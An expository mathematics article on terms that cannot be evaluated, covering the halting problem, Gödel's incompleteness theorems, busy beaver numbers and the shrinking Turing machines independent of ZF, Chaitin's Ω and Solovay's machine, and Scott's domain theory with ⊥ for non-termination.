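# Mathematical terms that cannot be evaluated: what they mean, how much to believe about them, and how to decide

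## Three ways a term can fail to have a computable value

In mathematics and logic, a term is an expression used to name an object, such as "2+3", "the largest prime below 100" or "the output of this program". *Naming the largest number* (2018) compares terms to singular noun phrases with a definite article. Most terms in everyday mathematics reduce, meaning that applying fixed rules finitely many times turns them into an explicit value, but some never do. A program may run forever and so have no output. The digits of a number may follow no algorithm. The axioms of mathematics may guarantee that a term has a value without determining which one.

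Logicians have studied terms that cannot be evaluated since the 1930s. Computer scientists later gave formal meanings to programs that never finish. Researchers who study reasoning under uncertainty ask how strongly to believe statements about such terms and how to make decisions that depend on them.

### Terms that reduce and terms that do not

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, builds every number from 0 with a successor symbol S, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Two of its axioms govern addition, and Riebel (2023), in *The Undecidability of BB(748)*, gives them as x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Read from left to right, they are rules for computing:

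2 + 3 = S(2 + 2) = S(S(2 + 1)) = S(S(S(2 + 0))) = S(S(S(2))) = 5

Each use of the second axiom moves one S to the outside. The first axiom then removes the 0, which completes the evaluation.

A program called loop has only one instruction, "to find the output of loop, find the output of loop". Applying this instruction to the term "the output of loop" gives back the same term every time, so it is easy to prove that the term has no value. Another program could detect this by watching loop return to a state it has already been in.

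Other programs run forever without repeating themselves. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe one that searches for larger and larger twin primes (pairs of primes two apart) and prints a digit for each pair. If there are only finitely many pairs, the program eventually prints its last digit, then searches ever larger numbers without finding another pair. It never returns to an earlier state, so an observer has no repetition to detect.

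### The halting problem

A program halts if it stops after finitely many steps. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it does, but a program that is still running after a billion steps may halt at the next one or never.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a program D could. We could then write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and uses D to check whether p halts when given its own text. If D outputs yes, q loops forever, and if D outputs no, q halts. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when D outputs that it doesn't. D is wrong in either case, so no such D can exist.

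Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the argument about q there. Turing's machines were designed to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no program decides whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits, and that none decides whether a given machine ever prints a given symbol. The second question is essentially the halting problem, since one can rewrite any program to print a special symbol exactly when it stops. Stephen Kleene published a self-referential proof for halting itself in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

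### Uncomputable numbers and digits out of reach

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) is about real numbers. A number is computable if some machine can write out its digits one after another. Both π and e are computable, and so is every number that ordinary calculation produces.

Turing also showed that some well-defined numbers are not computable. One example is defined from a list of all the programs that print an infinite sequence of binary digits. The number's nth digit is the opposite of the nth digit that the nth program prints. This defines exactly one sequence of digits, but no program prints it, because it differs from the nth program's output at the nth digit. The obvious way to compute the number fails at the first step, because making the list would require deciding which programs keep printing forever.

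In this sense, the infinite sequence as a whole is uncomputable, but any single digit is computable. The digit is 0 or 1, so either the program "print 0" or the program "print 1" outputs it correctly. The difficulty is knowing which program to use.

The googolth digit of π, at position 10^100, presents a much milder difficulty, which comes from limited physical resources rather than the limits of algorithms or axioms. A short program would print the digit if left to run, so the term reduces. But a machine that writes out the digits in order would have to write a googol of them, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

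### What a theory proves and what it leaves open

A theory consists of axioms that a program can list and rules of proof that a program can check. Apart from PA, the theories that matter most here are Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) and its extension ZFC, which adds the axiom of choice and is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language. A statement is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it.

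Logicians sort statements by the kind of search that would settle them. A Σ1 statement ("sigma-one") claims that a search will find a number with some property that we can check in finitely many steps. "Program P halts" is Σ1, where the number is the length of the run. A Π1 statement ("pi-one") claims that no such number exists. "P never halts" is Π1, and so is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because it claims that there is no counterexample. The negation of a Σ1 statement is Π1, and vice versa.

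PA proves every true Σ1 statement, because if a program halts, the record of its run is finite and PA can verify it line by line. The same is not true of Π1 statements, because no finite record of a search shows that the search will keep failing.

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems. The first, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, states that any consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its language. The second states that no such theory can prove its own consistency. *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) tells general readers that there will always be true statements that do not follow from the axioms. This is correct for any one set of axioms, but it does not mean that some truths are unprovable in every theory, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia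 of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, any statement has a proof in some theory, if only in one that takes the statement as an axiom.

Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a formula of arithmetic can express that another formula has a proof. He then constructed a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own unprovability. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a survey of long-running programs, gives a version with programs that is easier to follow. Let T be a theory such as PA or ZFC, and let M be a program that lists the theorems of T and halts if it reaches the theorem "M never halts". (The recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own text in this way.) If M halts, then T proves that M never halts, because M halts only on reaching that theorem. But T also proves that M halts, by verifying the finite run, so T is inconsistent. Therefore,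 if T is consistent, M never halts and T does not prove this.

The second theorem comes from carrying out the same argument inside T. T proves "if T is consistent, then M never halts". If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove "M never halts", and a consistent T does not prove that.

### The running examples: Z, z, h and c

Let Z be the program that goes through all proofs in ZF, one after another, and returns 1 if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, Z runs forever.

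People have written Z out in full. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes such a search, then constructs a 7,910-state machine that serves a similar purpose but uses a statement about graphs instead of searching through proofs directly. Others have since shortened the instructions a great deal. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 215-state machine from October 2026 that searches the proofs of ZF directly. The choice between ZF and ZFC makes no difference here, because the two theories prove the same statements about which programs halt.

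Three terms serve as examples throughout: z is the output of Z, h is 1 if Z halts and 0 if it does not, and c is 1 if the continuum hypothesis (CH) is true and 0 if it is not. Georg Cantor showed in 1874 that there are more real numbers than natural numbers, meaning that the two sets cannot be matched one to one. CH states that no set of real numbers has a size strictly between the two. Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC does not refute CH, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that ZFC does not prove it, both assuming that ZFC is consistent.

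From here on, we assume that ZF is consistent and that whenever ZF proves that a program halts, the program does halt. Logicians call the second property Σ1-soundness or 1-consistency.

If ZF is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove "Z never halts". Ruling out a proof of "Z halts" takes the stronger assumption, Σ1-soundness, because a consistent theory can prove false halting claims. For example, if ZF is consistent, it remains consistent when "Z halts" is added as an axiom, since otherwise ZF would refute "Z halts" and thereby prove its own consistency. Yedidia and Aaronson call "Z will run forever" independent assuming only consistency, which is not quite enough. Koellner's *Independence and Large Cardinals* (2010) includes the stronger assumption in its statement of the theorem. Most mathematicians take Σ1-soundness for granted, but *Curious properties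 of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018), which needs a machine like Z for a result in algebra, mentions an argument that ZFC might prove that some machine halts when it does not.

On these assumptions the examples compare as follows.

| Term | Value | What ZF proves about it |
|---|---|---|
| Output of loop | None | That it has none |
| z | None | That any value would be 1, but not whether there is one |
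| Turing's diagonal number | One definite real number | That it exists, but not what all its digits are |
| h | 0 | That it is 0 or 1, but not which |
| c | Disputed | That it is 0 or 1, but not which |
| Googolth digit of π | One definite digit | Which digit it is, by a calculation too long to carry out |

Like the output of loop, the term z has no value, but proving this requires more than ZF. One sufficient theory is ZFC plus the axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite number. As Koellner explains, this theory proves that some level of the universe of sets satisfies all the axioms of ZFC, and axioms that are all true in one structure cannot contradict one another.

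Unlike the definition of z, the definitions of h and c cover every case. Z either halts or does not, so ZF proves that h has a value, but it proves neither h = 0 nor h = 1. Some digits of Turing's diagonal number are further examples. If ZF correctly settled every digit, a program could print them all by searching for the proofs, but no such program exists. The same is true of busy beaver numbers and the digits of Chaitin's Ω, which are also uncomputable.

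### Why an independent claim of non-halting is true

If "P never halts" is independent of a theory T that can verify finite runs, as PA and ZF can, then P never halts. If P did halt after some number of steps, T could prove that it halts by verifying those steps. T would then refute "P never halts", contradicting independence.

The argument works for every Π1 statement. If someone showed that PA neither proves nor refutes Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture would be true, because an even number that violated it would let PA refute it by simple arithmetic. Likewise, if the statement that a program halts is independent of PA, the program never halts.

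This argument has limited use, because every proof that a statement is independent of T assumes or establishes that T is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so no statement is independent of it. In the case of Z, the consistency of ZF is what is in question. Someone who doubts that h is 0 will equally doubt that "Z never halts" is independent of ZF, so the argument gives them no new reason to change their mind. There is also no general method for recognising independent claims of non-halting. If there were, a program could decide the halting problem by running P, searching for a proof that P never halts and testing for independence, all in parallel.

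The argument also fails for statements only slightly more complex than Π1. For example, "P halts on every input" means that infinitely many searches all succeed. A counterexample would be an input on which P runs forever, and no finite run can show that it does. According to a note on Wolfram Science, the unprovability of such a statement therefore does not settle whether it is true.

### Why the argument does not reach the continuum hypothesis

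CH is much further from anything a finite search could settle. A counterexample to CH would be an infinite set of real numbers of intermediate size. No program could print it out, and no finite calculation could verify its size. ZFC need not be able to prove CH if it is true or disprove it if it is false, so its failure to do either is no evidence about whether CH is true.

ZFC cannot prove that any given program halts exactly if CH is false, so the argument about non-halting cannot be applied to CH through such an equivalence. This follows from Koellner's account of interpretability. One theory is interpretable in another if there is a translation that turns the theorems of the first into theorems of the second. For the theories at issue here, this holds exactly when the second proves every Π1 statement that the first proves. Gödel's and Cohen's methods show that ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH are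 both interpretable in ZFC. Suppose ZFC proved CH equivalent to some Π1 statement π, such as the statement that a particular program never halts. Then ZFC + CH would prove π, so ZFC alone would prove π, and therefore CH. But ZFC does not prove CH. The same reasoning applied to ¬CH shows that ZFC cannot prove CH equivalent to a Σ1 statement either.

Settling CH would not help with halting questions. In *question*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Burgess (2015) quotes William Tait's observation that ZF proves the same arithmetical sentences with or without the axiom V=L, which implies both the axiom of choice and CH. So someone who learned that c is 1 and added CH to the axioms would be no closer to proving that h is 0.

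Philosophers and set theorists disagree about whether c has a definite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes two camps. Pluralists, such as Cohen, hold that the independence results showed that the question has no answer, and that one may adopt either CH or its negation as an axiom. Non-pluralists, such as Gödel, hold that CH is either true or false and that mathematicians need better axioms to find out which. Gödel hoped that axioms asserting the existence of very large infinite numbers would settle it. These axioms settled many other independent questions, but the standard ones do not decide CH. The dispute has no close parallel for h, because anyone who accepts that there is a fact about what a program does at every step also accepts that Z either halts or does not.

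### Denotation, credence and choice

What a term denotes, how confident to be in statements about it, and what to do when something depends on it are separate questions, and answering one may leave the others open. The googolth digit of π is the simplest example. The term denotes a definite digit, and more logic would not clarify what it denotes. Yet LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* gives 0.5 as the intuitive probability that the digit is odd, although arithmetic determines the answer. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this value, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Someone offered a bet on the digit must still accept or refuse it.

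The questions of meaning, belief and decision are even more distinct for z. If z denotes nothing, there is no value to be uncertain about, but one can still have a credence that Z halts. One also still has to decide what to pay for a contract that pays z dollars, and what its holder receives while Z is running. Similarly, a pluralist about CH may deny that c has a value and still need a policy for a contract that pays c dollars.

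## Numbers that a theory cannot pin down

The indicator h is either 0 or 1, but ZF does not prove which. For some other numbers, ZF proves no upper limit, or proves the values of only finitely many binary digits. The best-known examples are busy beaver numbers and Chaitin's Ω, each of which combines the answers to many halting questions into a single number.

### Busy beaver numbers

A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step it is in one of finitely many states. Given the current state and the symbol in the current cell, its rules either halt it or determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

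The busy beaver number BB(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts when started on a tape of 0s. Since there are only finitely many n-state machines, ZF proves that BB(n) exists.

Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) gives the first five busy beaver numbers as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The fifth took the longest to establish. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online team made up mostly of amateurs proved that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or runs forever.

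No program computes BB(n) for every n, because such a program would let us solve the halting problem. We could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt.

### Why proving a value would prove consistency

Let M be a Turing machine that, like Z, halts if and only if ZF is inconsistent, and let n be at least the number of states of M. Suppose ZF proved that BB(n) = k for some explicit number k.

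1. M has at most n states, so ZF proves that M either halts within k steps or never halts. (If M has fewer than n states, we can add unused ones.)
2. If ZF is consistent, M is still running after k steps. ZF proves this by verifying the steps one by one.
3. ZF therefore proves that M never halts.
4. ZF also proves that M would halt if ZF were inconsistent, so ZF proves its own consistency.

By the second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove any statement of the form "BB(n) = k" for this n. Aaronson means this when he says, in his June 2025 blog post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, that BB(n) is independent of the axioms.

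The argument also works if k is only an upper bound, so ZF does not prove that BB(n) is below any number we could write out. ZF does prove every true lower bound, because a single machine that halts after m steps shows that BB(n) is at least m.

Conversely, someone who knew the true value of BB(n) could in principle find h and settle whether ZF is consistent by running M for BB(n) steps. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that PA proves the consistency of ZF if we add the true value of BB(n) as an axiom.

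### How small the machine can be

The size of M determines how early in the sequence the argument applies. Aaronson says a simple implementation of the proof search would have millions of states. Yedidia's 2015 thesis gave the first explicit bound, 340,943 states. Yedidia and Aaronson reduced it to 7,910 the next year. BusyBeaverWiki gives the following history.

| States | Date | Found by | Formal verification |
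|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None known |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None known |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None known |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | None known |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None known |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None known |
| 588 | 12 July 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | None known |
| 549 | 16 July 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | None known |
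| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | None known |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None known |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Jeff Ketchersid, with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | With GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | With Claude |

The 215-state machine was still the record for ZF in early November 2026.

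The older results are less certain than the newest ones. The 7,910-state machine depends on a theorem of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. O'Rear's machines and their successors don't need the theorem because they search for contradictions directly. But Ligocki and House, in notes on the results down to 432 states, warn that such technical constructions could contain minor bugs. The machines with 254, 230 and 215 states come with proofs in Rocq, a language in which a computer checks every step.

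Some of the savings come from choosing simpler axioms. M can search the proofs of a theory other than ZF, as long as that theory is inconsistent exactly when ZF is. The machines of O'Rear, Riebel and Wade leave out the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. The 230-state machine uses a theory that appears to have just one axiom schema (a pattern that generates infinitely many axioms), according to a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026).

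A later post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 a contributor used ChatGPT 6 Astra to find an even smaller machine, with 192 states, that halts exactly if New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is an alternative set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. The machine does not improve the bound for ZF, because ZF proves that it never halts. This follows from the accompanying Lean proof, which shows that New Foundations is no stronger than a theory whose consistency ZF proves.

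Stronger axioms don't remove the limit either. ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves that Z never halts, but it cannot prove its own consistency, so the same argument applies to it with a different machine. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for ZFC plus the axiom that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, which are much larger than the first inaccessible cardinal. Matthew House built it in February 2026 by adding axioms to Wade's 432-state machine.

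### Why the axiom of choice makes no difference

A machine that searches for contradictions in ZF also tests ZFC, because a contradiction in either theory leads to one in the other. The direction from ZF to ZFC is immediate, since every proof in ZF is also a proof in ZFC.

For the other direction, Ligocki and House describe a translation based on Gödel's constructible universe, a collection of sets that Gödel built up in stages from explicit definitions. Throughout a proof, the translation changes "for every set" to "for every constructible set" and "there is a set" to "there is a constructible set". ZF proves the translated version of every axiom of ZFC, including choice, so we could translate any ZFC proof of a contradiction line by line into a ZF proof of a contradiction. A similar translation shows that leaving out regularity is harmless.

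The same method explains why the two theories prove the same statements about which programs halt, and therefore why BB(n) becomes independent of both at the same n. Every natural number is constructible, so the translation does not change the meaning of a statement about halting. BusyBeaverWiki derives this agreement from a more general result, Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem.

### Where independence begins

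ZF can prove the value of BB(5) but not that of BB(215), so the first value it cannot prove is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). The lower limit comes from the 2024 proof of BB(5), which is written in Rocq. Rocq's underlying theory is stronger than ZF, but BusyBeaverWiki notes that the proof uses no technique unavailable in ZF.

Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF cannot determine the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot determine the value of BB(10). In his 2025 post, he considered lowering the figure for ZF to 7, 8 or 9 because BB(6) had turned out to be so large. BusyBeaverWiki gives the lower bound BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, where 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one before. The value of that tower is the number of 10s in a second tower, and the value of the second is the number of 10s in a third, which equals the bound.

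This is weak evidence for independence. It shows that six-state machines can carry out elaborate computations, which makes it more plausible that slightly larger ones encode questions that ZF cannot settle. But ZF can prove that a machine halts after an enormous number of steps, and the proof of a large value may be short. When a reader asked why size should matter, Aaronson replied, "Truthfully I have no idea", adding that it seemed right to adjust his guess downwards. BB(6) was still unknown in November 2026, partly because finding it requires determining whether a machine called Antihydra halts. Nobody has shown that BB(6) is independent of ZF.

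The fall from 432 states to 215 in October 2026 shows that the earlier machines were far from optimal, but it doesn't show how much smaller a machine can get.

### Chaitin's Ω

A busy beaver number is the length of the longest finite run among machines of a given size. The number Ω, which Gregory Chaitin introduced in 1975, is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that halt.

Fix a programming language whose programs are strings of binary digits and take no input. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin for each digit, the chance of producing a particular program p with |p| digits is 2^−|p|. Ω is the sum of these chances over the programs that halt:

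Ω = Σ 2^−|p|, for all p that halt.

For example, if the only halting programs were 0 and 110, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary.

The sum could be infinite if programs were not self-delimiting. There are 2^k strings of length k, each with probability 2^−k, so the strings of each length contribute 1 in total. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) shows that self-delimiting programs avoid this problem by assigning each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. The program 01001 gets the interval from 9/32 to 10/32, which has length 2^−5. No program is the beginning of another, so the intervals do not overlap and their lengths add up to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality.

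### Whether Ω is a probability

In a part of the paper written with Manizheh Jalilvand and Behzad Nikzad, Salehi argues that Ω is not really a probability. If we give every self-delimiting set of strings a total, calculated as Ω is for halting programs, the totals break the rule that probabilities of separate events add up. For example, the sets {0, 10} and {1, 00} have no string in common, but each has a total of 3/4, so together they make 3/2, which is more than the maximum probability of 1.

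Salehi also points out that random digits may not form a program at all. The probabilities of all programs then add up to less than 1, so 1 − Ω is not the probability of getting a program that runs forever. Salehi proposes dividing Ω by this sum, which gives the probability that the digits form a program that halts, given that they form a program.

The usual reply, in a passage that Salehi quotes, is to toss the coin forever. Each set of finite strings then corresponds to the event that the infinite sequence of tosses begins with one of those strings. The two sets above correspond to overlapping events, because a sequence that starts with 00 begins with both 0 from the first set and 00 from the second, so their probabilities need not add up. Ω is the probability that the sequence begins with a halting program, and this definition satisfies all the laws of probability.

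Salehi is nevertheless right that 1 − Ω includes the probability of tossing a sequence that never forms a program, as well as that of tossing a program that runs forever. Whether such sequences count as failures to halt is a matter of definition, but it is natural to count them if the machine reads the tosses one at a time and waits for more. The incompleteness results hold either way, because Salehi's correction divides Ω by a computable number and the quotient is still uncomputable.

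### Why a theory settles only finitely many bits

A program can approximate Ω from below. At stage N, it runs every program of up to N digits for N steps and adds 2^−k for each k-digit program that has halted. The totals never decrease and get arbitrarily close to Ω, but no program can calculate in general how close they are.

Suppose that ZF proved the first n binary digits, or bits, of Ω, where n is at least the length of Z in this language. Let q be the number that these bits form, so that Ω lies between q and q + 2^−n. If a program of at most n bits halted after the approximation reached q, it would add at least 2^−n and push the total above Ω. So if Z is still running then, it will never halt. ZF can verify these steps, so it would prove its own consistency.

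Chaitin also showed that ZF can prove the values of only finitely many bits of Ω, even scattered ones such as every thousandth bit, because the bits of Ω cannot be compressed. Given the first n bits, a program can work out which programs of up to n bits halt, collect their outputs and print a string that is not among them. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string, so any program that generates the first n bits of Ω must have at least n − c bits, where c does not depend on n.

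If ZF proved infinitely many bits, a program could search its proofs until it found k of them. It would then need a list of only the other bits up to the last of these positions. This would save k bits, minus the few needed to specify k, and for large enough k the saving would exceed c. So ZF proves only finitely many bits. (Σ1-soundness ensures that the bits it proves are correct.)

Chaitin proved that for every consistent and sufficiently strong theory there is a constant c such that the theory cannot prove of any particular string that its shortest program has more than c bits, even though all but finitely many strings do require more than c bits. In 1974 he also suggested a broader claim, that axioms can never prove a theorem containing more information than they do. Salehi reviews several attempts to make this claim precise and finds that they fail. For instance, ZF proves N + 1 = 1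 + N for every number N, including numbers whose shortest description is much longer than the axioms.

### Solovay's machine

The number of bits of Ω that ZF can determine depends on the programming language. If the one-digit program 1 halts immediately, it contributes 1/2 to Ω, and ZF proves that the first bit is 1. But in 2000 Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine, one that can run any program in a suitable encoding, for which ZFC cannot determine any bit of Ω.

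The construction uses self-reference. While running ordinary programs, the machine also searches the proofs of ZFC for a theorem that gives the value of some bit of the machine's own Ω. If it finds one, it makes extra programs halt, if necessary, to give that bit the opposite value. It also limits the total contribution of later programs so that they cannot change the bit back. ZFC could verify that this had happened, so it would also prove the opposite value and be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the search never succeeds, and ZFC does not prove the value of any bit of this Ω.

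We can still work out that the first bit is 0. If it were 1, finitely many halting programs would together contribute more than 1/2, and ZFC could prove this by checking their runs. Like h = 0, "the first bit is 0" is a true Π1 statement that ZFC does not prove.

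## Treating non-termination as a value

BB(215) and Ω both exist, although ZF cannot determine BB(215) or more than finitely many bits of Ω. The term z, however, names nothing, because Z never halts. Larger expressions that contain z, such as z + 2 or "5 if 3 > 2, otherwise z", therefore have no clear meaning. Domain theory, a branch of mathematics that Dana Scott founded in 1969, solves this by assigning the same extra value, ⊥ (pronounced "bottom"), to every computation that yields no result.

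### The information order

Mathematicians usually study functions that have a value for every argument. Programs often compute partial functions, which have no value for some arguments. We can't simply exclude the programs that compute partial functions, because no general method identifies them. In *A type-theoretical alternative to ISWIM, CUCH, OWHY* (Scott, 1993), which he wrote in October 1969 and circulated privately for years, Scott represents partial functions by ordinary ones. Wherever the program yields no result, the function has the value ⊥. (Scott originally wrote Ω for this element, which has nothing to do with Chaitin's number.)

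If ⊥ behaved like one more number, a program could test for it and so solve the halting problem. Scott therefore ordered values by how much information they contain. The notation x ⊑ y means that y agrees with x wherever x is defined, and may also be defined where x is not. When ⊥ is added to the numbers, ⊥ ⊑ n for every number n, but two different numbers are never related by ⊑. For example, 0 ⊑ 1 is false because 0 is already fully defined and differs from 1.

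A function f is monotone if x ⊑ y implies f(x) ⊑ f(y). More information about the input may then add to the output but never changes what is already there. We can also order functions by defining f ⊑ g to mean that f(x) ⊑ g(x) for every x, so that g gives at least as much information as f on every input.

Scott also required functions to be continuous. This matters when the input is a function with infinitely many values. A computation that halts can have looked up only finitely many of them, so its result follows from a finite part of the input. Formally, if f₀ ⊑ f₁ ⊑ f₂ ⊑ … is a chain of improving approximations with limit f, and H is continuous, then H(f) is the limit of H(f₀), H(f₁), H(f₂), ….

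Some monotone operations fail this condition. Let H(f) be 0 if f has a numerical value at every natural number, and ⊥ otherwise. Let fₙ(x) be x for x up to n, and ⊥ beyond that. Each H(fₙ) is ⊥, but the limit of the fₙ is g(x) = x, and H(g) is 0. A program for H would have to check infinitely many values before returning 0.

In November 1969, a month after writing the paper, Scott found that the same ideas apply to much more than numbers. He also gave a mathematical meaning to the untyped lambda calculus, a formal system in which any function can be applied to any other. The paper had argued at length that this system had no such meaning, and Scott left the paper unpublished because the discovery seemed to have made it obsolete. *Outline of a Mathematical Theory of Computation* (Scott, 1970) presents the more general theory, in which every type of data is ordered by approximation.

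### Recursive definitions and least fixed points

Consider this definition of a function on the integers:

f(n) = 1 if n = 0, otherwise f(n − 2).

Since f appears on both sides, this is an equation for f, and it may have several solutions or none. Let F be the operation that turns any function g into the function F(g) with

F(g)(n) = 1 if n = 0, otherwise g(n − 2).

The solutions are the functions that F leaves unchanged, called its fixed points. We can find the one that the program computes by starting with the function f₀ that is ⊥ everywhere and applying F repeatedly, so that f₁ = F(f₀), f₂ = F(f₁) and so on.

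| n | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(n) | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₁(n) | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₂(n) | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₃(n) | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Limit | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | 1 |

The function fₖ contains the results that the program reaches with fewer than k recursive calls. Every fₖ maps all odd inputs to ⊥. This is true of f₀, and if it is true of fₖ, then fₖ₊₁(n) = fₖ(n − 2) = ⊥ for every odd n, because n − 2 is also odd. On input 3, for example, the program calls itself on 1, −1, −3 and so on, without ever reaching 0. Negative even inputs also give ⊥, because their calls never reach 0 either.

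Many other functions satisfy the equation. It requires only that f be 1 on the non-negative even numbers, have a single value on all odd numbers and have a single value on all negative even numbers. For example, f could be 1 everywhere, or it could be 7 on the odd numbers and 12 on the negative even numbers. The limit of the iterates is the solution in which both of these values are ⊥.

Scott proved that this method works for every continuous F:

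1. Since ⊥ is below everything, f₀ ⊑ f₁. Applying the monotone F to both sides gives f₁ ⊑ f₂, then f₂ ⊑ f₃ and so on, so the iterates form a chain. Let f be its limit.
2. By continuity, F(f) is the limit of F(f₀), F(f₁), F(f₂) and so on. This is the same chain without its first member, so F(f) = f.
3. Let g be any solution. Then f₀ ⊑ g, so f₁ = F(f₀) ⊑ F(g) = g, and likewise for every later iterate. Therefore f ⊑ g.

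The limit is thus the least fixed point, which has only values that all solutions share. The program loop, whose output is defined as its own output, corresponds to the equation x = x. Every value solves this equation, and the least solution is ⊥. No number solves x = x + 1, but ⊥ does, because adding 1 to a computation that never finishes gives another computation that never finishes.

### Adequacy

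These examples suggest that ⊥ corresponds to running forever. Plotkin (1977) proved this for PCF, a small programming language based on Scott's 1969 system. PCF has numbers, truth values, conditionals, functions and recursion. Its rules reduce an expression step by step, while domain theory separately assigns the expression a denotation, the value it stands for. Plotkin's adequacy theorem is that a program denotes a number exactly when it reduces to that number.

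A program therefore denotes ⊥ exactly when it never reaches a value. Such a program usually runs forever, but PCF has no rule for subtracting 1 from 0, so that expression gets stuck and also denotes ⊥.

One direction of the theorem is easy, because no reduction step changes what an expression denotes. For the other direction, suppose a recursive program denotes 5. Its value is the limit of a chain of approximations, and a chain of numbers and ⊥ can change only once, from ⊥ to a number. Some approximation is therefore already 5, and it corresponds to a version of the program that can call itself only a fixed number of times. Plotkin showed that this restricted version reduces to 5, and therefore so does the original program.

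The theorem lets us find the denotation of z. The search that Z performs has the recursive definition

s(n) = 1 if proof number n is a ZF proof of a contradiction, otherwise s(n + 1),

and z is s(0). The kth approximation to s(0) is 1 if there is a contradiction among the first k proofs, and ⊥ otherwise. Since ZF is consistent, every approximation is ⊥, and so z = ⊥.

But ZF cannot prove "z = ⊥", because it is equivalent to "Z never halts". Domain theory gives z a denotation but doesn't make it easier to find out whether Z halts.

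### What a program can do with ⊥

A function is strict if it returns ⊥ whenever its argument is ⊥. Addition is strict in both arguments, so z + 2 = ⊥. If the constant function g(x) = 0 ignores its argument, it is not strict, and g(z) = 0. Whether multiplication is strict depends on how we program it. If it evaluates both factors first, then 0 × z = ⊥, but if it stops as soon as it finds that the first factor is 0, then 0 × z = 0. "If p then x else y" is strict in p but not in x or y, so "if 3 > 2 then 5 else z" is 5.

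However, no program can convert z into h. Such a program would compute a function t with t(⊥) = 0 and t(1) = 1. Any function that a program computes from the values of its arguments is monotone, so ⊥ ⊑ 1 would imply t(⊥) ⊑ t(1), which is 0 ⊑ 1. This is false because 0 and 1 are different numbers.

In terms of time, t would have to print 0 after finitely many steps, while its argument was still running. If the argument then halted with 1, the 0 would be wrong and too late to change.

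There are nine functions from {⊥, 1} to {⊥, 0, 1}, and five are monotone. Two of these always return the same number, and the other three return ⊥ when their argument is ⊥. So a program that uses z can ignore it or wait for it, but it cannot return one number if z is 1 and a different number if evaluating z never finishes.

This result concerns programs that can only run their argument and use its result. A program that also has the text of Z can, for example, search the proofs of ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, find in finite time a proof that Z never halts, and print 0. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no such method works for every program.

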